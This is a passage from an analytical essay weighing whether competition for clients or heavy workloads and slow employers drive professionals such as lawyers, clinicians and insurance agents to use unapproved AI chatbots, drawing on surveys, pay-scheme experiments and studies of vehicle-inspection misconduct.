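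Some professionals feel similar pressure without having any clients to lose. *Corporate Inaction on AI Casts a Long Shadow* (Zimick, 2026) covers respondents to the Thomson Reuters survey who work in companies' own tax, legal and compliance departments. In the tax and legal group, 58% said that key stakeholders were pressing them to move faster on AI. Zimick, a Thomson Reuters executive, describes the use of public chatbots as "a survival instinct" for many. In these departments 36% used unsanctioned tools, against 34% of the whole sample, so the share among everyone else must have been slightly lower. The difference is too small to mean much, but if competition for clients were the main cause, people in private firms should have used such tools much more.

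### The threat to insurance commissions

Insurance agents have a more personal reason to worry, since a chatbot might sell policies without them. *$15 billion of the insurance industry is at risk from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a March 2026 report in which analysts at BofA Global Research, Bank of America's research arm, estimated how much of agents' income is exposed. Six insurers paid independent agents more than $15 billion in commissions in 2025, largely on simple policies such as standard home and car insurance. The analysts think AI could do a significant part of the work of 20,000 to 30,000 American agents, and that 10% to 20% of current business could bypass agents and brokers.

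Investors were already afraid on 9 February 2026, when shares in insurance brokers and agencies fell 9% after two online insurance companies launched assistants that use ChatGPT technology. The shares rose 7% over the next three weeks. The analysts don't expect agents to disappear, but they expect an agency business's growth, which now seems to be 3% to 7% a year, to slow to 1% to 5%.

Other evidence suggests that the threat is still mostly a forecast. Independent agents wrote 87.7% of US commercial insurance premiums in 2025, according to *The broker is not going anywhere* (Lucas, 2026). *AI shopping agents are coming for personal lines. Is small commercial next?* (Snape, 2026) reports an analyst's view that the simplest small-business policies could be vulnerable, although business owners have been surprisingly reluctant to give up human advice. In a 2026 GlobalData survey, only 9.2% of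 commercial brokers in Britain named AI as the biggest threat to their business, according to *AI emerges as growing competitive threat to commercial brokers* (Gibson, 2026).

Customers' habits are already changing, though. *Small business insurance buyers now arrive pre-briefed by AI chatbots* (Davis, 2026) describes buyers who consult a chatbot before they speak to an agent and expect different things from the agent as a result. Someone who has just had an instant answer from ChatGPT may not want to wait two days for a quote. In the two-agent example, this would let a faster rival take more clients.

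### Accounts from agents and brokers

In *AI Chatbots Are Taking Agents From Newbie To Pro In Record Time* (2026), an article from the property news site Inman, one chatbot user says projects that took ten hours now take minutes. Carrie Lysenko, chief technology officer of the brokerage eXp Realty, says in the same article that estate agents want to know whether AI can help them answer clients faster, simplify paperwork or market a listing better. Faster answers and better marketing win clients, while simpler paperwork mostly saves time, so her list includes both competition for clients and saving time as possible reasons for unapproved use.

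The trade press also tells agents that they will lose clients if they hold back on AI. Crawford (2026), in *While you went silent, another agent took your client*, an opinion article on Inman, says a "mental block" about AI is making agents lose their contacts. In Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Artificial intelligence will not replace real estate agents* (2026), a former chief executive of Realtor.com predicts that a small group of agents will use AI strategically and leave the rest far behind. The writer was about to launch a credential and online course for agents, and hopes the divide grows. Pipitone (2026), in *These 2 types of Realtors are emerging in the AI era*, interviewed agents across the United States and found that most already use AI but few have rebuilt their work around it. An agent who reads that 82% of colleagues use AI may feel behind, even if most of them use it only to edit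 emails.

*Experimenting or executing?* (Snape, 2026) quotes Kasey Connors, who runs the technology council of the Big "I", as saying that insurance agents also hear from their peers about clear gains in efficiency. "Your agency down the street might be doing x, y, z", she said, and agents then feel that they must do everything at once. She advised them to solve one problem at a time. However, when the association asked agencies why they wanted AI, the top answers were operational efficiency (60%) and staff productivity (52%). Those answers fit the workload explanation better than the competition one, although an agency that saves time can also use it to take on more clients.

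Insurance Journal's *Why AI Will Redefine Independent Agency Performance* (2026) says that agents who embrace AI will win more complex accounts and serve two, three or even five times as many clients. It also warns that employees may be testing generic tools with client data. In *Agents are using AI. Their agencies mostly aren't*, Sellers (2026) reports that most American independent agents use AI at work but few agencies have formally adopted it. An employee who acts on the trade press's claims may therefore have only a personal account to use.

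Financial advisers seem more cautious, since more than half of those in the FUSE survey cited compliance and similar hurdles. None of these accounts comes from someone who admits to using an unvetted tool to keep up with a rival. They show that people in these trades feel rushed, and many of the people pressing them to move faster have something to sell.

### Whether clients want unvetted tools

One objection is that clients who ask for AI are not asking for unvetted AI. The corporate clients in the Thomson Reuters survey wanted better work, and most would presumably be alarmed to find their contracts in an associate's personal ChatGPT account. A firm could satisfy them with a vetted tool, in which case competition would push firms to buy such tools sooner.

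Suppose the two agents in the example can also use a vetted chatbot that saves the same time and wins the same clients as the unvetted one, but has an expected cost of 2 instead of 10. Neither would then choose the unvetted chatbot. If both use the vetted one, each ends up with 50 + 4 − 2 = 52, which is more than they had with no chatbot. Competition leads to unvetted use only if there is no vetted tool yet or if the unvetted one wins more clients.

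Many professionals lack a vetted tool. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 41% of those who use AI at work lacked tools that protect confidential data, draw on authoritative sources and give reasoning they can defend. In the example, an agent who waits a year for approval while a rival uses a chatbot earns 30, but would earn 44 by using one too.

An unvetted tool could also attract more clients, perhaps because it is newer or has fewer restrictions. If its user takes 60 of the fees from a rival who sticks to the vetted tool, that user ends up with 60 + 4 − 10 = 54, more than the 52 each gets when both use the vetted one. The rival has 40 + 4 − 2 = 42 and would get 44 by switching, so both switch and end up with 44. If the unvetted tool brought in only 55, its user would have 49, and both would keep the vetted one. Supplying a good vetted tool therefore ends the competitive pressure to use an unvetted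 one, unless the unvetted one brings in enough extra fees to cover its extra risk, which is 8 here.

Clients could discourage unapproved use if they could see which tools professionals used. A home seller can judge how fast an agent replies and how well the listing reads, but can't see the terms on which a chatbot company stores a mortgage statement. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran experiments on markets in which experts know better than their customers what service the customers need. Most of the human experts chose to rely on AI when they could. Where rules made the use of AI transparent, these markets worked better than markets with human experts alone. Where experts could hide it, the gains disappeared and the experts still had bad incentives. The experiments did not compare vetted with unvetted tools, but clients who can't see whether a professional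 uses AI can't reward careful use of it.

The objection that competition may well favour vetting is strongest for large law and accounting firms, because their corporate clients have lawyers and purchasing staff who can ask which tools a firm uses and write the answer into the contract. Someone selling a house or insuring a van rarely asks. The people who serve such customers often work on commission, and some work alone, with no employer to supply an approved tool. For them, vetting means reading a supplier's terms in unpaid time, while a rival may be answering their next client.

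## The view that workload and slow employers drive it

Hospital doctors and government lawyers seldom lose income when a client goes elsewhere, yet some of them also use unapproved AI tools. Two explanations for this don't depend on competition. One is that their employers provide no AI tool or a poor one, or take too long to provide one. The other is that they have more work than they can finish. Both may apply to the same person, but they call for different remedies, because a hospital that buys a good chatbot still has the same number of patients per doctor.

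### Missing, poor or late tools

Much of the case against employers rests on the Thomson Reuters survey, in which 34% of all professionals used unapproved tools. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Adoption Often Slow + Chaotic, TR Survey Finds* reports that the share was 41% among those who say their organisation is moving too slowly on AI. (It is a coincidence that 41% of AI users in the same survey lacked professional-grade tools.)

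The gap between people who complained that their organisation was too slow and everyone else must be wider than seven points, because the 34% for the whole sample includes those who complained. Its size depends on how many did. In the most impatient group, professionals who want AI to reinvent their work, 55% complained, so the share in the whole sample was presumably lower. If it was 55%, about 25% of those who did not complain used unapproved tools. If very few people complained, that figure would be close to 34%. Slow employers may therefore account for a gap of up to 16 points, but between a quarter and a third of those who did not complain also used unapproved tools.

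Even that gap may have another cause. In the same impatient group, 61% use AI several times a day, compared with 44% of the whole sample. Someone keen on AI will probably find any employer slow and be quicker to open a personal account. Thomson Reuters lists convenience, curiosity and "pressure to keep up" as possible motives, but doesn't measure how common each is.

Of the roughly 38 providers in Wolters Kluwer's sample who had used an unapproved tool, 45% (about 17 people) said they did so mainly for a faster workflow, and 24% (about nine) because the tool worked better than the approved ones. Healthcare Dive reports that 27% of providers and nearly 40% of administrators either wanted better functions or had no approved product. Subtracting the 24% leaves about 3% of providers, or one person, whose main reason was that the hospital had approved nothing. Clinicians therefore seem to object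 to the quality of approved tools rather than to a lack of them.

People who work with hospitals mostly blame the lack of good tools. In Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026), Andy Fanning, who runs the healthcare company Optura, calls unvetted AI use "an unmet need" and traces it to years of tight technology budgets. Jessica Lamb, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, says in the same article that the problem has shrunk now that most organisations have a chatbot they are comfortable with and clearer rules for using it. Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* describes a survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a company that publishes doctors' pay. It found that 67% used AI daily while their employers' formal rollouts lagged.

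British general practitioners (GPs) had often heard nothing from their employers about generative AI. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,005 of them in January 2025. A quarter used generative AI in clinical practice, and 71% of those users used ChatGPT. Of all the GPs surveyed, 85% said their employer had not encouraged its use, 91% said their employer had not forbidden it, and 95% had received no training. A GP whose employer has taken no position isn't waiting for a slow approval. The 35 GPs whose employers had banned AI were more likely to use it than the others. Bans may not work, or practices may ban AI after finding that their doctors already use it.

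### Too much work

Wolters Kluwer's *Operating in the dark* cites an estimate that an American primary care doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to give every patient the care that guidelines recommend. Doctors can't do all of that work, and a chatbot that drafts a referral letter in a minute lets them do more of it. The figure is the time that ideal care would take, not the hours that doctors actually work.

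The best evidence for insurance comes from a June 2026 report by the design firm Cake & Arrow, which interviewed 16 agents and brokers in 13 US states. Their experience ranged from six months to more than 30 years. According to Risk & Insurance's *Insurance Agents Are Using AI Faster Than Their Firms Can Govern It* (2026), most had received tools with little guidance, and some didn't know whether they could use AI software already installed on their work computers. Several used personal ChatGPT accounts for work, which their employers could not see.

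One of them, a commercial account manager, looked after a large "book", the set of clients and policies assigned to her. She was unsure whether her firm allowed her to use her personal ChatGPT account, but she was not asking many questions because she relied on it. "I'm honestly not sure how I'd manage a book this large without it," she told the interviewers. Her account supports both explanations, because her firm had given her too many clients and no clear answer about AI. She also had a reason not to seek approval, since a refusal would have left her with the same clients and no chatbot.

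Cake & Arrow also found that the people most likely to use unauthorised tools were often among the most productive, which makes managers reluctant to stop them. Sixteen interviews can show that such people exist but not how common they are. The firm also has a commercial interest in finding that agents are overloaded and badly equipped. Its report promotes its own design for an AI sidebar that sits beside an agent's existing software, as Bacudo (2026) notes in *Cake & Arrow says insurance AI needs better workflow fit*.

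*18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, a 2025 article from the technology news site 404 Media, draws on a public database of court filings with AI errors to collect lawyers' formal explanations and apologies to judges. A lawyer in Indiana had three days to file a brief, gave it to a paralegal and did not check the draft carefully. Another in South Carolina blamed haste and a naive understanding of the technology. A lawyer in New York had recently lost her husband, and another described months of dizziness and then malware on his office computers. A Texas lawyer's regular assistant was away on the day of filing. The lawyers blamed their assistants most often.

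Some of these explanations sound like overload, but the lawyers giving them are trying to avoid punishment. Wanting to take more cases than a rival will not earn a judge's sympathy as a short deadline or a death in the family may, so we should expect lawyers to leave competition out of their explanations whether or not it played a part. 404 Media does mention that some lawyers cited pressure from their firms and the profession generally to get through more cases.

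The explanations also mostly concern why nobody had checked the citations, not why anybody had used AI, because the judges wanted to know how invented cases had reached the court. Several of the lawyers had not used a consumer chatbot. A lawyer in Louisiana blamed an AI feature of Westlaw, a legal research service that many firms pay for, and lawyers in Washington, DC had relied on the AI assistant of its competitor Lexis.

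### What each explanation predicts

Asking people why they use unapproved AI tools won't distinguish between the explanations, because an overloaded doctor, an associate with a clumsy approved tool and an estate agent trying to beat a rival would all answer that it's faster. The explanations do make different predictions about who uses these tools most and what would change their behaviour.

| | Slow employers | Too much work | Competition for clients |
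|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest unapproved use | People whose employer offers nothing useful | People with the largest caseloads, however they are paid | People whose income depends on winning clients |
| Effect of a good approved tool | Most unapproved use stops | Use falls if the tool saves as much time | Some people continue, to gain an edge |
| Use of the time saved | No prediction | Rest, or clearing the backlog | More clients |
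| Effect of having fewer clients | None | Use falls | Use stays the same or rises |

The last row separates workload from competition most clearly. A newly licensed estate agent with two sales a year has plenty of free time but badly needs clients. That agent has little reason to use an unvetted chatbot if overload is the cause, but more reason than almost anyone if competition is. None of the surveys of unapproved use covered such people.

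In focus groups for Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, British GPs said that saving time was the greatest benefit of AI. They said they mostly used the time to rest and work less overtime, rather than to offer more appointments as policymakers had hoped. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 71% of users said that the tools reduced their workload. This is good evidence that workload matters to GPs, but it is weak evidence about insurance brokers, because few GPs need to compete with one another for patients.

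### What happens when the company supplies a tool

In two surveys by the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026), most people with a company AI tool also used personal ones. One survey covered 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Of those whose employer provided AI, 88% also used personal AI tools for business tasks, often to save time. The other covered 574 Australians, 38% of whom were expected to use AI in their jobs. Of that 38%, 85% had been given a company tool and 86% used personal ones.

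These figures are strong evidence against the idea that people use their own tools only because they have nothing else. But both surveys covered all kinds of work, so they provide little evidence about licensed professionals in particular. Some employers also allow personal tools, so using one isn't necessarily unapproved, and a person who put a single work question to a personal chatbot might have answered yes. Still, Cake & Arrow found the same pattern in interviews with insurance agents and brokers, according to Risk & Insurance.

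A defender of the slow-employer explanation can reply that the company tools were bad. Gartner's advice that companies make their tools easier to use supports this reply, as do the 24% of clinicians who preferred the unapproved tool's functions. But if every use of a personal account is taken as proof that the company's tool was not good enough, no evidence could count against the explanation. A fairer test would look at people whose employer pays for the same chatbot they use at home. If they still use a personal account for work, poor quality is not the reason.

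Records of what people do give a more favourable picture. The security company Netskope monitors traffic from its customers' staff to online AI services. Its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* shows that over the previous year the share of AI users on company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, while the share on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%. The share using both rose from 4% to 9%, so only about 15% of the people with company accounts (9 out of 62) also used a personal one, far below Gartner's 88%.

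Both companies may be right. Netskope presumably misses an employee who types a question into a personal phone, while that employee would answer yes in Gartner's survey. The true figure is probably between the two. Netskope sells software that detects unapproved use, which gives it a reason to make the problem look large, so its finding that the share of personal use fell is fairly credible.

Although the share of users on personal accounts fell, their number rose. In the average organisation, the number of people using these AI services tripled over the same year. A company that started with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have had 300 a year later, 141 of them on personal accounts. Company accounts seem to move most existing users off their personal ones, but new users arrive faster than companies give them accounts. This supports the slow-employer explanation better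 than the surveys do.

The pattern holds in healthcare. Healthcare Digital's *Netskope Threat Labs* reports that the share of healthcare AI users on company-managed tools rose from 18% to 67% in 13 months, while 43% still used personal accounts. These shares total 110%, so at least 10% of users used both.

*Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, from the Royal College of General Practitioners, reports a survey of more than 2,100 British GPs carried out with the Nuffield Trust. It found that 13% used AI tools from their practice, 11% used tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. If these groups don't overlap, 17% used a practice tool, and about a quarter of those also used their own, compared with about one in eight of the remaining 83%. GPs with a practice tool were therefore more likely to use one of their own, which is the reverse of what a simple shortage of practice tools would produce.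 The GPs who used both may simply be the keenest on AI.

### People with heavy caseloads and slow employers who hold back

If workload and slow employers drive the use of unvetted AI tools, American public defenders should be the clearest case. They are lawyers whom the government pays to represent people who can't afford one, and some in Utah had as many as 525 cases each. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people with experience of this work. One said that her office had to test every new technology and get the funding approved, which was slow and uncertain. All 17 had tried AI, but ten had never used it professionally. They cited cost, office rules, confidentiality and tools that weren't good enough. The interviewees said they would never enter information that identified a client into a system unless their office had approved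 the system or it had passed a strict confidentiality check.

Public defenders don't compete for clients, so the competition explanation would predict this result. The support is modest, because six of the 17 people interviewed were law professors, and a lawyer talking to researchers on a video call has good reason not to admit a breach of confidentiality. Still, the interviews suggest that overload isn't enough by itself to drive the use of unvetted tools. An overloaded lawyer also has less time to learn a new tool and check what it writes, and a criminal defendant can lose far more from a leak than a house seller can.

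In the Thomson Reuters survey, unapproved use was 34% among 736 people in law firms (*Actionable insights for law firm leaders*, 2026) and 36% among 404 people in companies' own departments. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives about 27% for government professionals and attributes their use to lengthy procurement and to staff trying to keep up with their workload. If lengthy procurement were the main cause, government should have had the highest rate of the three, not the lowest. However, government staff may use less AI of any kind or face stricter penalties.

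Corporate departments pose a similar problem for this view. Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for corporate leaders* (2026) reports that 59% of their staff lacked tools that meet professional standards, compared with 41% of AI users in the whole survey. Yet the rate of unapproved use in these departments was almost the same as in the whole survey.

### Where the workload comes from

A heavy workload can itself be a result of competition. Suppose a divorce lawyer charges $3,000 a case and handles 60 cases a year at 30 hours each. She earns $180,000 for 1,800 hours of work. If rivals cut their fee to $2,000 and she has to match them, she needs 90 cases to earn the same, which would take 2,700 hours. A chatbot that cuts each case to 20 hours brings her back to 1,800. If a survey asked why she used it, she could truthfully say that she had too much work, without mentioning her rivals. If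 the rivals could cut their fee only because they had chatbots, her workload is a result of the rat race.

Thomson Reuters expects that firms using AI to handle more work with the same staff will see their advantage shrink as competitors adopt it too, leaving everyone with more cases. But some overload has nothing to do with rivals. Tax and audit firms struggle to hire enough qualified people, and a public defender's caseload depends on arrests and budgets.

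The insurance account manager may have so many clients because her agency undercut competitors to win business, or because two colleagues left and nobody replaced them. She would give the interviewers the same answer either way. Her agency's records could show whether the number of clients per account manager rose when the agency won new business or when it lost staff.

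## Does competition raise AI use

Professionals' own explanations for using AI can't separate the effect of competition from that of workload. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds of pay and recording what they do. Economists have run several such experiments with AI tools, and others have measured how competition changes the conduct of licensed businesses that don't use AI.

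### Pay by results and pay by rank

Han and Yi (2026), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption*, gave 289 people, mostly students, three short office tasks in a laboratory at Peking University. Participants had ten minutes to correct a flawed school news story, five minutes to guess which video in each of 12 pairs had drawn more views, and ten minutes to divide a charity's budget among four mental health programmes and explain the choice. A computer randomly assigned 208 participants an on-screen AI assistant, and the other 81 worked without one. Those with the assistant could pay 0.25 yuan, a few US cents, for unlimited use on one task.

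Han and Yi also randomly assigned participants to one of three pay schemes. Some received a fixed sum if they met a standard that most people could easily reach, others earned more the better they did, and the rest competed in a tournament. The researchers later put the tournament participants into groups of ten and paid them by rank. They did not know who their rivals were or how well their rivals had done.

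With fixed pay, participants used the assistant on 44.8% of tasks. Performance pay raised that share by 15.3 percentage points and the tournament by 12.2. The table shows how the effect varied between tasks.

| Task | Use with fixed pay | Added by performance pay | Added by the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the news story | 47.1% | 23.1 points | 19.1 points |
| Predicting video views | 25.7% | 4.9 points | 7.8 points |
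| Dividing the budget | 61.4% | 17.4 points | 8.8 points |
| All three | 44.8% | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

Neither performance pay nor the tournament had a clear effect on the video task, where participants had less reason to think AI would help. The tournament had no clear effect on the budget task. The overall results are also imprecise because only 208 people had the assistant. The true effect could plausibly range from 4 to 26 points for performance pay and from 1 to 23 points for the tournament.

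Commission resembles performance pay, because an agent who sells more earns more. Pitching against another agent for the same seller resembles the tournament, because only one can win. In the experiment, performance pay raised AI use at least as much as the tournament did, although nobody on performance pay had a rival. So if a survey found that people on commission use more unapproved tools than people on a salary, competition would not be the only possible explanation. They might use those tools just as much in a town with no other agents, if better or faster work earned them more.

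The tournament raised AI use most among people who thought AI would give them an advantage. Use rose among participants who rated the assistant's work at least as highly as their own, but not among those who rated it lower. The effect was also larger among those who expected few others to use the assistant, and mostly too small to distinguish from chance among those who expected many others to use it. One of them reasoned that AI would give the safe answer that most people choose, so in a group of ten it was better to write something different.

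This last pattern is weaker evidence than the main result. Han and Yi did not assign beliefs at random, and they asked about them only after each task, when people who had just used the assistant might assume that others had too. On the video task, participants with the assistant estimated on average that 59% of the others used it, when only 31% did. An agent who similarly overestimates rivals' AI use might adopt a chatbot to catch up with people who aren't using one, or might decide that it no longer offers any advantage.

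A larger experiment found the same effect of pay on people who received an algorithm's advice without asking for it. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024), almost 1,500 people estimated prices. Performance pay and tournaments both made participants rely more on the algorithm, and spend longer on the work, than fixed pay did. People can therefore rely more on a machine without putting in less effort.

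Telling some participants that the algorithm also drew on human expertise increased their reliance on it, especially among those with fixed pay. People paid by results may care less about who backs a tool as long as it seems to work. If so, a firm's assurance that it has vetted a chatbot would influence salaried staff more than agents on commission, but the experiment did not test vetting.

Older research suggested the opposite. An earlier abstract of the study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, cites experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives led people to work harder on their own and neglect a useful algorithm. The newer experiments deserve more weight because they are larger and involve tools more like those professionals use now, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that pay always has the same effect.

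### Parents who fear that their children will fall behind

Unlike the experiments on pay, those in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) changed how many rivals used AI. They studied parents of teenagers, who have a similar worry about being left behind. The two main experiments covered 1,992 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each parent stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's education.

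The researchers gave parents a reason to answer honestly. They chose one participant in a hundred at random and drew a random cash bonus for that person. If the parent's stated price was higher than the bonus, the parent received the subscription. Otherwise, the parent received the cash. If a parent values the subscription at $25 but says $15, and the bonus is $20, the parent gets $20 instead of a subscription worth $25. A parent who overstates the price can end up with the subscription when the cash was worth more, so the best answer is the true one.

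Parents named a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use. It was more than 60%, or around $11, higher at 80% use than at 20%, according to *AI for homework* (2026), a press release from ECONtribute, the German research cluster to which one of the economists belongs.

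Bursztyn and colleagues also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which pupils with unrestricted access to a chatbot later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills. In the first experiment, the price they would pay for a subscription hardly changed, but 57% of them would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. A parent can consistently pay for AI and prefer a ban, because a ban would also stop other children from using it, while declining the subscription affects only the parent's own child.

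Parents might pay more for AI when other teenagers use it because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. To test this, the researchers told parents in a later experiment that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The higher figure did not significantly change how good parents thought the product was or how many wanted a ban. Some parents wanted a ban but let their own children use AI. The most common reason they gave, cited by about 20%, was that children who didn't use it would fall behind.

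The study has weaknesses. The researchers excluded about half of the people who reached the question checking that they understood the payment rule, because they got it wrong. The rest saw all four situations together, which may have encouraged them to name a higher price for each one. The published version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, describes the result as a rat race, which would produce the observed combination of steady demand and growing support for a ban.

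These parents paid more when they expected others to use AI, whereas Han and Yi's tournament participants seem to have lost interest. The difference may come from what AI offered in each case. A teenager can benefit from better homework even if everyone else's improves, and may do badly as the only one without help. A contestant who submits the same budget plan as nine others gains nothing. The two-agent example falls between these cases, because the agent gains the same 14 units whether or not the rival uses the chatbot. Estate agents probably face both situations. An agent who replies slowly loses clients to rivals who all use the same chatbot to reply quickly, but using that chatbot to write listings doesn't win clients if every listing reads the same.

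If professionals react like the parents, a licensing body's warnings about AI would make them more worried and more willing to accept a rule for everyone, but would persuade few to stop on their own. This conclusion is tentative because a second experiment, which did not mention the short-term benefits of AI, found that the warning had a somewhat larger effect on demand. Professionals would also have more to fear than parents from breaking a rule, but less to fear from harm to a client than parents would from harm to their own child.

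### When the person who decides can see the AI use

People who compete for work may also use less AI if the person choosing between them disapproves of it. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork in July 2025 to classify blurred images. The freelancers chose an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to the AI's answer. A human resources specialist scored them afterwards, and 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay.

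Freelancers who knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of all images. Those who knew that the specialist would also see how often they switched did so on 26.2%. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, although they knew that the specialist had been told to score them on expected accuracy alone.

Almog explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and the expected penalty for switching to the AI's answer. If the AI is right 85% of the time and a freelancer is 80% sure of an answer, switching improves the odds of being right. But a freelancer who expects to lose marks for switching will keep the 80% answer and switch only when less sure than that. Freelancers were partly right to expect a penalty. When rehired freelancers scored one another, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay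 depended on picking accurate partners. Almog also cites research in which doctors thought less of the clinical skills of colleagues who relied on generative AI.

All the freelancers were competing for the second job, so the experiment measures the effect of having their AI use seen, not the effect of competition. It suggests that competition would raise AI use less among professionals whose clients or managers can see it. Home sellers usually can't tell whether an agent or an AI tool drafted a listing, but a hospital or law firm that records every prompt can see when its staff use AI. A clinician or lawyer who worries about looking unskilled might prefer a personal account that nobody at work can see. Almog's freelancers didn't have that option, so we don't know how many would have chosen it.

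### Garages that lose drivers by failing them

The people in the AI experiments had no licence to lose and broke no rule by using the tool. But the New York garages in Bennett and colleagues' study of vehicle testing were licensed, and they broke the law when they passed a car that should have failed. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less.

Each additional garage within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) was associated with passing roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Each added rival had a smaller effect than the one before, and those after the sixth had none. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, so the garage lost repair work worth far more than the test.

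Garages in crowded areas might pass more cars for reasons other than competition, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 garages that tested only their owner's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities. These garages had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were close by. Competition also had a larger effect on cars whose results were easier to fake. A mechanic could erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, and the rules made this easier to get away with on models from before 2001. The comparison with AI tools is more apt because a personal chatbot account is also easy to use and hard to detect.

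In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of testing stations, and these audits and consumer complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. That is about one sanction for every 40 audits, a risk that may have been too small to outweigh the value of keeping a customer.

The inspectors earned an hourly wage and gained little directly from passing a car. Earlier research cited by Bennett and colleagues found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. Competition can therefore affect salaried people through their employer. A salaried lawyer at a firm that is losing clients may feel pressure to work faster, so comparing professionals on commission with those on salary would miss some of the effect of competition.

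A newer study of vehicle inspections in Chile supports the finding from New York. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, report that false results appear as soon as a second inspection company enters a market. Giving each market to one company lowered approval rates and vehicle emissions without making the service worse. In an April 2026 version of the paper, Barahona and colleagues describe a coordination problem so severe that only a single company per market can solve it. Estate agents are unlikely to be given local monopolies, so the remedy doesn't transfer easily, though the mechanism might.

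Clients, unlike drivers, don't want the rules broken, so for unvetted tools it would help more to know whether competition makes people check less. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment on this. When participants knew their peers' methods or results, those paid by relative performance gathered less evidence than those whose pay did not depend on others. Seeing both methods and results was associated with less evidence gathering only when rewards were competitive. An agent who reads about a rival's success with an unvetted chatbot is in a similar position, since the story describes both the method and the result. But the experiment was not about AI, and its participants were not choosing tools for a client's papers.

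### What these studies leave out

None of these studies observed licensed professionals choosing an AI tool that their firm had not approved. The garages were licensed but had no AI, while the students, parents and freelancers used or priced AI tools that nobody had forbidden. Taken together, the evidence makes it reasonable to expect that competition raises unapproved use to some degree, but the size of the effect is a guess.

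Han and Yi's participants also paid a small, certain fee as soon as they used AI, about a twentieth of the bonus for a task if one participant's figure of 5 yuan is right. A professional who pastes a client's file into a consumer account pays nothing that day but takes a small risk of losing their licence later. Han and Yi say that compliance rules, data security and colleagues' expectations could strengthen, weaken or reverse the pattern they found.

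The experiments also offered participants either one AI tool or none, so they can't show whether competition leads people to use an unvetted tool when a vetted one is available. The competition and slow-employer explanations differ mainly on this point.

None of them compared AI use between towns with many rivals and towns with few, between people on commission and people on a salary, or between the self-employed and employees. The closest figures come from the Thomson Reuters survey, which reports separately on law firms, government and companies' own departments, but these groups differ in so many ways that comparing them gives only weak evidence about competition.

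### A study that would settle it

An estate agency with many offices could run the most useful experiment. Half of the offices, chosen at random, would send each website enquiry to whichever agent answered first, and the other half would give enquiries to agents in turn. Half of each group would receive a vetted chatbot immediately and the others six months later. Every office would have the same commission rates and rule against unapproved tools. The researchers would record each agent's caseload, because quick agents would end up with more clients.

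If the slow-employer explanation is right, unapproved use should be much lower in offices with the vetted chatbot, however they hand out enquiries. If competition is the cause, unapproved use should be higher in offices where agents race to answer. The most informative comparison is between racing and non-racing offices that both have the chatbot. If unapproved use is still higher in the racing offices, competition has an effect that supplying a tool doesn't remove. If the difference appears only in offices without the chatbot, competition makes agents want AI, and the employer's delay leads them to use unapproved tools.

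Measuring unapproved use would be the hard part. Suppose 34% of agents in the non-racing offices use unapproved tools, as in the Thomson Reuters survey, and racing adds 12 points, as the tournament did in Beijing. If everyone answered truthfully, the researchers would need about 260 agents on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of the users denied it, the measured difference would shrink to 6 points, and the researchers would need about 700 on each side. To make the same comparison only among offices with the vetted chatbot, they would need about 2,800 agents in all, assuming similar rates of use. All these numbers would be larger because agents in the same office influence one another.

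A list experiment, in which people report only how many items on a list apply to them, would encourage honesty, but the harmless items add so much random variation that the study would need nearly 5,000 agents on each side to detect the same 12-point difference. A more practical design would ask everyone directly and use a list experiment on a smaller group to estimate how many people lie. The agency could also count visits to AI services from its own network, though that would miss agents who use their phones.

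Because brokers who work alone can't be randomised by office, researchers could instead adapt the method that Bursztyn and colleagues used with parents. They would offer each broker two subscriptions to the same chatbot, one on consumer terms and one with a contract that protects clients' data, and ask what the broker would pay for each. Some brokers would first be told the true share of rivals in their area who used AI. If those brokers would pay more than the others for both subscriptions, competition would be increasing demand for AI in general. If the difference were larger for the consumer version, competition would be pushing brokers towards the unvetted tool.

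A professional association could more cheaply add questions about approval, pay and the number of nearby competitors to its annual survey. Crowded markets are mostly in cities, where agents may also be younger and keener on technology, so the survey would need a comparison group that doesn't compete for customers, like the police and university garages in New York. Agents who sell only one builder's houses, or lawyers who work only for their employer, might be suitable. A change in the law that let new competitors into some states but not others, as happened when nurse practitioners gained the right to prescribe, would be better still.

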